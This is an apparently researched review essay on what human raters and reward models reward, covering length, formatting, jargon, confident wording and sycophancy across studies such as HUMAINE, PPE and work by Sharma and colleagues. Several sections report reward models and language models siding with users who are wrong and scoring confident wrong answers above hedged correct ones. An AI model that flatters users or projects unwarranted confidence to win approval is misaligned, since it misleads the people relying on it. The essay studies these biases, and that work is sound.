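The way responses are produced can make raters appear to have a preference they don't hold. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability is associated with a 34-point drop in win rate. Raters were probably rejecting irrelevant answers rather than environmentalism. Of the raters, 75% described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and when the researchers read the examples, they found sustainability mentioned where the user had no use for it. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and was advised to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake. Another wanted help building a first website, and the losing response began with the environmental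 impact of web hosting. A reward model trained on these labels might still mark down sustainability when a user asks about it.

### The minority who want paragraphs

Community Alignment also records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much raters' preferences differ. They let β vary between raters and assumed that its values follow a bell curve. For prose instead of lists, the curve has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, which is the largest of any feature and well above the next largest, 0.22.

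The average win-rate change of −48 points means that the prose response wins only about a quarter of the time, but the researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. They got this figure from the part of the bell curve above zero, not by counting people who consistently chose prose, so it depends on the curve's assumed shape. The evidence that raters differ is stronger, because estimates from two separate halves of the raters gave similar rankings of which features divide people most. Preferences about prose also varied with age, gender and education.

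A reward model that scores a response the same way for everyone will serve this minority badly. Movva and colleagues learned a separate weight for this feature for each rater, using up to 16 of the rater's conversations. This improved AUC on the rater's other conversations by up to 1.1 points. The gain is small, but the method doesn't adjust the model to anyone's politics.

### HUMAINE

The datasets above come from different periods, and most of the models in them are old. HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), is more recent. A participant in the UK or US picks a topic and chats with two anonymous models side by side, sending every message to both. After at least three messages, the participant picks the better model or calls a tie on four criteria (task performance; communication style; fluidity of interaction; and trust, ethics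 and safety), and then overall.

By June 2026, 23,707 people had cast 50,769 decisive overall votes on 51 models, according to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. To see what predicted those votes, Prolific had a language model score the conversations on fourteen attributes, and it reports the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that scoring one standard deviation higher on an attribute multiplies a response's odds of winning (its wins per loss) by 1.28. If two responses are otherwise evenly matched, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

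| Attribute, as scored by a language model | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Chance of winning an even match (within-model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | not given | 1.31 | 57% |
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Fitting the user's situation | not given | 1.21 | 55% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Calibration (confidence that matches the grounds for it) | not given | 0.91 | 48% |

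The pooled figures treat all votes alike, so they mix the effect of an attribute with the strength of the models that tend to show it. Suppose a strong model wins most of its votes because its answers are useful, and it also flatters people. Flattering responses will then win often in the pooled data, even if flattery has no effect on the votes. For the within-model figures, Prolific added a strength term for each model, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The odds ratio then reflects whether a model does better than usual against the same opponent when its response is more flattering than usual.

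The odds ratio for sycophancy falls from 1.33 in the pooled data to 1.12 within models (95% interval 1.10 to 1.15), so about 60% of the association disappears on a logarithmic scale. Prolific attributes the lost part to "weak models that happen to be sycophantic", but weak models tend to lose, so if they did most of the flattering, the pooled figure would be lower than the within-model one. The drop suggests instead that the stronger model in a match tended to be the more sycophantic, which is hard to reconcile with Prolific's remark that models relying on flattery rank near the bottom. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't rescore them to find out what went wrong.

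The distinction matters for training because a reward model is given the text of a response but not the name of the model that wrote it. It could therefore learn something closer to the pooled association and score flattery too highly.

Prolific's main claim is that people choose substance over surface qualities by about 2.5 to 1. The ratio compares votes for a more effective response that was neither longer nor more flattering with votes for a less effective response that was longer or more flattering. The gap between these two groups was only about 10 percentage points of votes in mid-2025 and about 6 in 2026, so most votes belong to neither group. Prolific thinks the gap is shrinking because models have become closer in quality, so surface qualities decide more votes.

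### How predictable the choices are

Prolific's best predictors used everything it could measure about a conversation and picked the response people chose about 66% of the time. Adding an LLM judge that read both responses improved accuracy by about one percentage point. Little else helped as much, including information about the rater's past judgements. Prolific also had a language model explain past choices, turned the explanations into new features and scored those features without revealing which response had won. With these features, predictions were 1.4 percentage points less accurate, so the explanations were less useful than they sounded.

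Attempts to predict raters' choices with more than 66% accuracy have failed, but 66% may not be a true limit. The errors are concentrated in comparisons where the two responses are much alike on every measured attribute. In those cases, raters may be responding to a real difference that the features don't capture, or they may choose differently on another day. Prolific can't tell which, because it hasn't yet shown people the same comparison twice. Movva and colleagues' best reward model for Community Alignment reached a similar accuracy, 68.7%.

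Prolific also found that one statistical factor accounts for 65% of the variance in the five ratings that people give. Someone who likes a model overall tends to rate it higher on style, task performance and everything else, a pattern known as the halo effect, which is a good reason not to treat the ratings as five separate measurements. Prolific suggests that the 65% explains the 66% ceiling, but that doesn't follow, because the first number is a share of variance and the second is the share of correct guesses in a task where random guessing gets 50%. A predictor that could detect a person's overall impression perfectly would get nearly every vote right, whatever share of the variance that impression explained.

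In about 17% of the votes, participants preferred the overall loser on at least one dimension, for instance choosing the friendlier model while rating the other one better at the task. In about 42%, they preferred the overall winner on every dimension, with at most one tie. In the remaining 41%, they preferred the winner on some dimensions and rated the rest as ties. People tended to repeat their own pattern, 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, but age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judge.

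These findings depend on scores from a language model. If that model has its own preferences, its scores for achieving the user's goal may partly measure whether a response is the kind language models prefer. The scores may also be too coarse to distinguish between good responses. In the earlier round that Petrova and colleagues describe, the judge gave 92.6% of conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for goal achievement. Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, so HUMAINE provides little evidence about how people weigh those attributes.

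Like the study by Movva and colleagues, HUMAINE is correlational, since nobody altered a response to see whether the vote changed. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that ordinary people have better taste than the field assumes, because it sells access to human participants and offers HUMAINE to AI labs on its product page, *Beyond Technical Evals*. That is no reason to reject the figures, but an independent group should reproduce them before anyone relies on the smaller effects.

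### Why the studies seem to disagree about length and formatting

In PRISM, longer responses got higher scores. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, adjusted for which model wrote them, and found that responses one standard deviation longer scored an average of 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. In HUMAINE, by contrast, the more verbose response was slightly less likely to win.

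Chen and colleagues counted words, whereas Prolific used a language model's score for verbosity, which may reflect padding more than length. Prolific similarly notes that long responses win when the length makes them more complete and lose when they are "verbose-but-empty". In PRISM, people also saw longer responses as more factual and informative.

The models also changed between the two studies. PRISM dates from late 2023, and its median response was 57 words, so an extra sentence or two could easily add something useful. HUMAINE participants compared models from 2025 and 2026 and complained about "walls of text". They also read several responses from each model before voting, which may make repeated wordiness more tiresome than a single long answer. Extra length could well help up to a point and then stop helping, so both results could be right for the responses people saw.

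Movva and colleagues hold length constant, so their analysis doesn't settle whether length predicts which response people choose. When they left out this control, features resembling length appeared among the preferred ones.

The findings on formatting don't directly contradict each other, since Prolific publishes no odds ratio for lists or headings. The difference in model controls still matters when comparing the two projects. Movva and colleagues adjusted only for length, so LMArena's 19-point advantage for headings and lists could partly reflect better models using more of them. That can't explain the 48-point penalty for prose in Community Alignment, because one model wrote all the responses.

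## Do reward models favour clear answers, or long and formatted ones?

A clear response is easy to follow and specific enough to use. Good answers often have headings, lists, longer explanations and technical terms too. Preference labels don't record why a response was preferred, so a reward model can predict many labels by rewarding these features instead of clarity.

*RewardExplainer* (2026), which describes a method for explaining reward models' choices, treats clarity, correctness and coverage as genuine improvements, and unnecessary length, formatting and "prestige language" as possible shortcuts. Whether a feature is an improvement or a shortcut depends on the request, since a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow but would be odd in an apology. To find out which attributes of a response a reward model favours, researchers need to change one attribute at a time, which the correlational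 studies in the previous section did not do.

### Rewriting each response twice

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran such a test on five attributes: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones) and sycophancy. None of these is the same as clarity, but jargon usually makes a text harder to follow, vagueness makes it less specific, and structure and length can make a response look clear and thorough whether or not it is.

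The researchers had GPT-4o write an ordinary response, then rewrite it to increase one attribute, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. Comparing this rewrite with the original would be misleading, because GPT-4o may also have fixed an awkward sentence or altered the tone. So GPT-4o then shortened the longer version, and the researchers compared the two rewrites, since any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

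For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs. Two measures summarise the results:

skew = share of pairs in which r(version with more of the attribute) > r(version with less)

miscalibration rate = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

In one of their examples, two responses answer a question about the health benefits of exercise. The short one is a ten-word sentence about the heart, muscles and stress. The long one has 41 words and includes phrases like "muscular fortification through resistance training". Suppose a reward model scores the long response 3.2 and the short one 2.5, but two of the three raters prefer the short one. The pair then counts towards skew, because the long response scored higher, and towards miscalibration, because most raters disagreed with the model.

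The example also shows how hard it is to change only one attribute. The long version contains more jargon than the short one and some new information, such as a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day. A reward model that prefers the long version might be responding to its length, the jargon or the new information. For structure, the paper's appendix prints the wrong instruction for the second rewrite, one about removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but readers can't check how the researchers produced the unstructured versions.

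### Where reward models and people differed

| Attribute increased | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration rate, reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | not given |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | not given | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | similar to people's | about 50% | about 41% |

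The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five attributes. On jargon and vagueness, they did no better than chance, which would give 50% disagreement. Always choosing the version with less jargon would have differed from people's choices only about 21% of the time.

Reward models had a low rate of disagreement with people about structure, but people chose the structured version in about nine pairs out of ten. Always choosing that version would therefore have led to disagreement only about 10% of the time. The result shows that reward models and people both strongly prefer structure, but not that reward models can tell when a list is unsuitable.

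The sycophancy results show why the researchers needed both measures. People and reward models chose the more agreeable version about equally often, but often in different pairs. The researchers also tested three LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which preferred the agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Among the other attributes, the judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

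The human labels are an unreliable standard for some attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate in which a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The rate for length is 71.9%, so all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the pairs. For structure, they agreed on about 42%. A reward model that goes against a two-to-one vote hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The 26-point difference in skew for length is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on getting any single pair right.

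Another problem is that the authors assigned the vagueness labels themselves instead of recruiting raters, because the questions were about research on language processing. They knew what they were testing and considered a preference for vague answers a clear flaw. In the example they print, the question is how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer is in prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization". Some of the apparent preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for structure again.

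### How much the training data explains

All four reward models were trained on the same preference pairs, which Skywork released in 2024. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one of the two responses was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

A small advantage in the labels can become a near-certain preference in the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 0.64 points. A reward model that learned this gap exactly would score the structured response 0.64 points higher in every pair of otherwise equal responses. Its skew would be 100%, even though it correctly estimated how often people prefer structure. Best-of-n has the same effect because it always keeps the highest-scoring response, however small the lead.

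Jargon had a slight advantage in the training data, but people mostly rejected it when GPT-4o added it to an otherwise similar answer. One likely reason is that technical terms in ordinary data often appear in responses that show better knowledge of the subject, and raters reward that knowledge, so the labels do little to train a reward model to penalise jargon. This would explain why the reward models showed almost no preference, with a skew of 47.5%, while people strongly preferred answers without jargon.

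The training data is a weaker explanation for the reward models' preference for length and vagueness. For both, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewriting test, yet the reward models favoured these attributes more than people did. Across all five attributes, having more of the attribute correlated at −0.12 with people's choices in the test and at +0.36 with the reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the attributes as nearly three times as predictive for the model, but the signs matter more than the sizes because they show that people, on average, slightly avoided what the model favoured.

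### Newer reward models and long answers

As early as 2023, *Loose lips sink ships* reported the scores that a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data gave to 4,000 responses. Longer responses tended to score higher. Developers have since tried to remove this tendency, and some may have overcorrected.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three are from Skywork's second generation, including the Qwen3-based 8B model that Chang and colleagues used for Rufus-Air. One is from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the last is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

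The researchers used school mathematics problems, because a solution can become longer without becoming more or less correct. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, along with its accuracy on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets about 25%.

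| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Correct solution at normal length | Correct solution made verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26.4% | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 69.8% | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Ai2 Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long. Its 83.7% in the last column therefore reflects a preference for long text, which in that column was the correct solution. The four newer models were instead less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. The Ai2 model, for example, preferred the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was of normal length, but 44% of the time when it was verbose. All four still chose the correct solution more often than not.

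Marking down padding is reasonable. A reader who wants the answer to a school problem has good reason to prefer 171 words to 477, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines tell raters to prefer the shorter response in a tie. But in each of these pairs one solution is wrong, and Fein and colleagues hold that length should never make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one. The paper describes checking the original solutions but not the verbose ones, so some of the lost accuracy could come from errors introduced during rewriting.

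Among responses to a single prompt, the same newer models' scores had little correlation with length. Fein and colleagues tested this by having a small model write 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts. The newer models' correlations with length ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 for general requests and were all within 0.03 of zero for mathematics, compared with 0.17 for general requests and 0.30 for mathematics for the DeBERTa model. The correlations were higher over all the responses in RewardBench 2, at between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. But that calculation mixes responses to different prompts, whose scores have no common zero, and some prompts may simply lead to both longer responses and higher scores.

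The newer models are nearly neutral about ordinary variation in length between responses to one prompt, but they penalise a solution lengthened to almost three times its original size. This doesn't contradict the 60.1% skew that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Their reward models were trained on an earlier generation of data, and their longer versions answered general questions, where extra words can add something.

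### When extra length is useful

When someone asks how long to boil an egg without saying whether they want a soft or hard yolk, a response that gives a time for each is longer and more useful than one that only says eleven minutes. The same number of extra words on the history of egg cookery would be padding. A reward model that ignored length could still distinguish between the two longer responses, but one that penalised length might reject both.

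People often favour more detailed responses, so the ideal correlation between score and length may not be zero. This is the main objection to treating any link between the two as a flaw, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes it while presenting a method for removing the link. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the corrected reward model, trained on the 2024 Skywork data, still had a correlation of 0.468 between score and length, the lowest of the methods compared. Such results are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the correlation should be.

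Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate useful length from padding. They propose that the quality a judge sees in a response is the sum of its desirability and the amount of information it contains. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. They measure information by entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Longer responses usually contain more information.

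In one experiment, GPT-4 answered 805 requests under various instructions, then compared each answer with its ordinary one. Repeating the ordinary answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version lost more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost more often than they won. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. An instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

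These results show that the judge's preferences didn't depend on length alone, but not that readers wanted the extra information. In one example, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer with several hundred words of analysis, while people preferred a much shorter one. Entropy is a poor measure of how much an answer tells the user, because unpredictable text can be irrelevant. The experiments used an LLM judge from 2023, and a reward model could behave differently.

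Treating length as pure noise can also cause practical problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that a length penalty during training shortened a model's responses but also made them more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

### Recognising who wrote the response

Besides length and formatting, a reward model may respond to the style of a particular language model, such as the phrases it often uses or the way it usually opens an answer. The reward model's input never includes the name of the model that wrote the response, but the style of the text may identify it.

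Fein and colleagues looked for this in 4,800 responses that 24 models wrote to real users' prompts. They calculated how probable each response was under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, including some that the reward models were built on. They then compared each model's figure with the median of the other nine. A response that is unusually probable under Qwen2.5 7B, for example, reads like something that model would write.

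The correlations between these figures and the reward scores were mostly weak, averaging about 0.1 in size. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text resembling Qwen2.5 7B's output, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest would account for about 14% of the variation in that reward model's rankings. The four newer reward models tended to give lower scores to text resembling the smaller Llama 2 chat model's output, or showed little or no difference, while the DeBERTa model tended to give it higher scores.

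The results give little support to the explanation that reward models favour the style of the language model they were built on. Skywork's smallest reward model, built on Qwen3 0.6B, slightly disfavoured text resembling that model's output.

Fein and colleagues conclude that style contaminates the scores, but their evidence doesn't establish this because they didn't hold quality constant. Qwen2.5 is newer than Llama 2, and responses that resemble its output may also be better. Scoring the same answer rewritten in each model's style would separate the two explanations.

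Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated which labels a reward model can predict from general patterns and which it has to memorise. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset, so that each preference pair was included in 20 runs and left out of five. If the model gives the response the human chose an average probability of 0.9 when the pair is in the training data and 0.3 when it isn't, the difference of 0.6 measures how much the model relied on memorising that pair.

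They did this for PRISM, whose responses come from 21 models, and for Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses. They also labelled the responses on 84 attributes and estimated how much each contributed to the results. In PRISM, the strongest influence was which model had written the responses. The reward model learned to predict that responses from certain models would win. When a response from one of those models lost, the reward model predicted the result fairly well if the pair had been in its training data and badly if it hadn't.

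The reward model learns to associate a style with winning, then memorises the exceptions. It doesn't store the author of each response, although the title might suggest that it does. The association has some basis, because people also tended to prefer the models that the reward model favours. It becomes a problem when a strong model gives a bad answer, or when a model in training can copy a winning style without improving its answers.

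The reward model treated length in much the same way. It predicted that people would prefer the longer or more complex response, even when that was inappropriate, and had to memorise pairs in which they chose the simpler one. In PRISM, the pairs that depended most on memorisation were those where the preferred response was short, sometimes only one word. This could matter for clarifying questions, which are usually short, although Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test them separately.

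Their main experiments used a model with only about 1 billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Each pair was missing from only five runs, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy. The attributes are also correlated, and the researchers say that establishing causes would require controlled changes inside the reward model.

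## Does a correct answer beat a confident or agreeable one?

A rater can see at a glance that a response is long or has headings, but has to know the answer or look it up to tell whether it is correct. Confident wording and agreement with the user are also easy to notice, so raters may choose a confident or agreeable response over a correct one.

### Predicting votes and picking the right answer

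*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that separately measures how well a reward model predicts human choices and how well it recognises correct answers. The human-choice part has 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 models, with votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, the voting website that later became LMArena. It measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the voter chose, excluding ties.

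The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from one model, and a program checks each response, for example by running the code. The researchers mostly left out prompts that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. They drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Because the same model wrote both responses, they often look alike, so differences in style help a reward model less than they do with the Arena pairs.

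Guessing would get 50% on either part. The table shows some of the results, all for models from 2024 or earlier.

| Reward model or LLM judge | Agrees with the human vote | Picks the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 59% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B (first generation) | 62.4% | 61% |
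| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 56.6% | 56% |
| Baseline that favours the longer response | 59.8% | 46% |

Choosing the longer response predicts votes better than five of the reward models did, but it is worse than guessing at finding correct answers. On coding problems, it picks the correct response only 31% of the time. A reward model that learns to favour longer responses could therefore agree with voters more often while getting worse at recognising correct answers.

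PPE's correctness and human-vote results rank reward models rather differently. For the nine well-known reward models that appear in both, the rank correlation is only about 0.4. OffsetBias, a model trained on data designed to remove biases, came second of the nine on correctness and eighth on human votes. But seven of the nine are within about six points of one another on votes and within four on correctness, so small differences in score can change the order a lot.

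Malik and colleagues found much closer agreement, a correlation of 0.93, across the 17 reward models they had used for reinforcement learning. Those 17 probably covered a wider range of quality, and a badly trained reward model will do poorly on both tests. Both results can hold if correctness and human preference are correlated across a range of weak and strong reward models but not among the good ones alone.

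The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that instructions matter too. Changing the prompt lowered its accuracy on correctness by nine points but its agreement with voters by only two.

The researchers used each of the nine reward models to label DPO data for the same small model, then collected 12,190 votes from Arena visitors on the trained models. The reward models' accuracy on human votes predicted the outcome better than their correctness results did. This is weak evidence that human-vote accuracy is the better target, because the outcome was also measured by human votes. When the researchers adjusted the final votes for style, human-vote accuracy became slightly less predictive, while the correctness results were as predictive as before. Voters also rated the model trained with OffsetBias clearly above the one trained with Skywork Llama 3.1 8B, although OffsetBias had been worse at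 predicting votes.

### How reward models score hedged answers

PPE doesn't show why a reward model prefers a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues tested one possible reason, confident wording, on the five reward models from their length experiment. They argue that a reward model that knows the subject should score answers in this order:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct but hedged) ≥ r(wrong but hedged) ≥ r(wrong and confident)

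The order of the four answers affects whether training encourages a model to express doubt. Suppose a confident right answer scores 3, a hedged right answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. If the model has probability p of being right, a confident answer scores 3p on average and a hedged one scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Hedging scores higher when p is below 50%, so training rewards expressing doubt when the model is probably wrong. If the last two scores are swapped, the averages become 1 + 2p for confidence and 2p for hedging, and confidence scores higher whatever the value of p.

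Most of the reward models had the second pattern. The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, trivia and mixed reasoning tasks. They compared "The answer is..." with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". The middle column below gives the lowest and highest results among the four sets.

| Reward model | Prefers the hedged version of a wrong answer | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged |
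|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| Ai2 Llama 3.1 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |

The one exception is the 63% for the Ai2 model on the trivia questions, where it usually preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer, as it should. In all other cases, the five reward models usually preferred the confident version.

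Hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On school mathematics, Skywork Llama 3.1 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The older DeBERTa model's accuracy fell the least, but it was lower to begin with.

The preference for direct wording mostly persisted when the reward model couldn't identify the right answer, which is when the preference can do harm. On the academic questions, Skywork Llama 3.1 8B scored direct wording higher 99.7% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

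All of these results depend on one vague hedge, "I'm not entirely sure", which gives the reader no reason for the doubt and no way to resolve it. A response that identified the uncertain step in a calculation would be more useful, and the reward models might score it differently. The questions also had short answers, so the figures provide little evidence about advice, where some caution may be part of a good answer.

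### Can a reward model tell when confidence is justified?

In an earlier experiment, Leng and colleagues (2025) appended confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to responses instead of using hedges. They measured the reward models' calibration, meaning how well their preference for confidence matched correctness. Fein and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reward models trained on preferences are commonly biased against uncertainty.

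They then ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured particular numbers on a scale. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first and which confidence label gave that answer its highest score. A well-calibrated reward model would prefer "high" on questions it can answer and "low" on the rest.

The correlation between the preferred label and success was weak even at its highest, 0.35 for Skywork Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.27 for the Ai2 model, 0.18 for Skywork Qwen3 8B and below 0.1 for the other two, with DeBERTa's practically zero.

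The best-calibrated reward model in this test is also one of those that almost always preferred direct wording in the other test. Its scores evidently contain some information about how likely it is to be right, but this has little effect on how it scores an ordinary hedge.

### Siding with a user who is wrong

Suppose a user asks which planet is the largest and adds, "I think the answer is Saturn." A reward model that would otherwise score "Jupiter" highest may prefer "Saturn". Fein and colleagues measured this with the same four sets of questions. They tested each reward model only on the questions it answered correctly when the user had expressed no opinion. Earlier tests had not done this, so they couldn't distinguish a model that deferred to the user from one that would have answered incorrectly anyway.

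| Reward model | Sides with the user when the user is wrong | Sides with the user when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Ai2 Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Ideally, a reward model would side with wrong users 0% of the time and with correct users 100% of the time. Both figures are needed because a reward model that marked down every agreement would get a perfect result with wrong users, but would train a language model to contradict people who are right. The figures also show that the two models fail in different ways. The Ai2 model almost always sides with users who are right, but it also sides with wrong users more than half the time, so it gives the user's opinion too much weight. DeBERTa sides with users about equally often whether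 they are right or wrong.

The cases where the user was right also help show how much of the result is noise. The researchers counted only questions for which Skywork Llama 3.1 8B had chosen the right answer without a suggestion, yet when the user named that answer, the model chose it only 89.3% of the time. A user's support is hardly a reason to reject a correct answer, so some of the original successes were probably lucky or depended on the exact wording of the prompt. The same instability may account for part of the 30.8% with wrong users.

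Users are also sometimes right when the reward model is wrong. On questions the Ai2 model had got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion from a user led it to the right answer 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the question set. For Skywork Qwen3 8B, which was much harder to mislead, the range was 35% to 57%. The researchers tried to remove the reward models' preference for agreement, but they couldn't reduce harmful agreement without losing useful agreement or causing other problems.

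The Ai2 model also sided with wrong users more often on school mathematics questions (76%) than on trivia questions (27%). The test covered only agreement about facts, not other forms of sycophancy such as praising a bad poem or encouraging an unwise plan.

### Where the concern about agreement came from

The best-known early evidence that human labels reward agreement is from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 24 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the human choice:

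P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ... + α₂₄φ₂₄)

Here φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight the researchers estimated for that feature. The formula includes all the features, so each weight describes one feature's effect when the others are equal.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in data it hadn't been fitted to. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. The formula did much better than the features that Movva and colleagues extracted from Anthropic's data without using the prompt. GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including what the user wrote, which is necessary to judge whether a response matches the user's beliefs.

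Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a response winning, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The definition of "authoritative" included being confident or forceful, possibly at the expense of nuance. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. All these effects were small, and no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

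The comparison somewhat favours agreement. The researchers asked separately about agreement with beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user implied, but reported a combined effect because the two estimates were hard to separate. They reported the other features' effects individually. GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful. If it missed some errors or misjudged some correct answers, part of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for correct answers, since users are often right.

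Fein and colleagues avoid that problem by using questions with known answers. In their tests, newer reward models side with wrong users less often than the old DeBERTa model does, though the Ai2 model is only slightly better. The evidence about people has also become more mixed. Sycophancy made little difference to votes in HUMAINE, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters showed no overall preference for the more agreeable rewrites. LLM judges did prefer those rewrites. Since language models label some of the newer preference data, a reward model's bias toward agreement may come partly from those labels instead of from human raters.

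### Would raters choose better if they could check?

One explanation for these preferences is that raters rely on confidence when they can't check the facts. Sharma and colleagues tested a version of this with 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and asked for a comment. One response agreed with the user as convincingly as possible. The researchers used best-of-n sampling to select it from 4,096 attempts. The other response corrected the user and explained the error. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without the internet or other fact-checking tools.

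The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They were judging responses to other people's misconceptions, so they had no opinion of their own to defend. Their mistakes are better evidence that a persuasive argument can mislead people than that people like being agreed with.

The preference model used to train Claude 2 also often preferred responses that agreed with a user's misconception to responses that corrected it. Across all the misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing response to a short correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions. Correct responses therefore did much better when they gave reasons. In a separate test on the hardest misconceptions, the researchers used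 the preference model to choose the best of 4,096 responses from a model told to agree with the user. About 75% of the chosen responses were still sycophantic. A scorer that always chose a truthful response if there was one would have reduced this to about 25%.

The preference model did better when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers. This result and the effect of the prompt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in PPE both suggest that a scorer may be able to recognise a correct answer but give correctness too little weight unless instructed otherwise.

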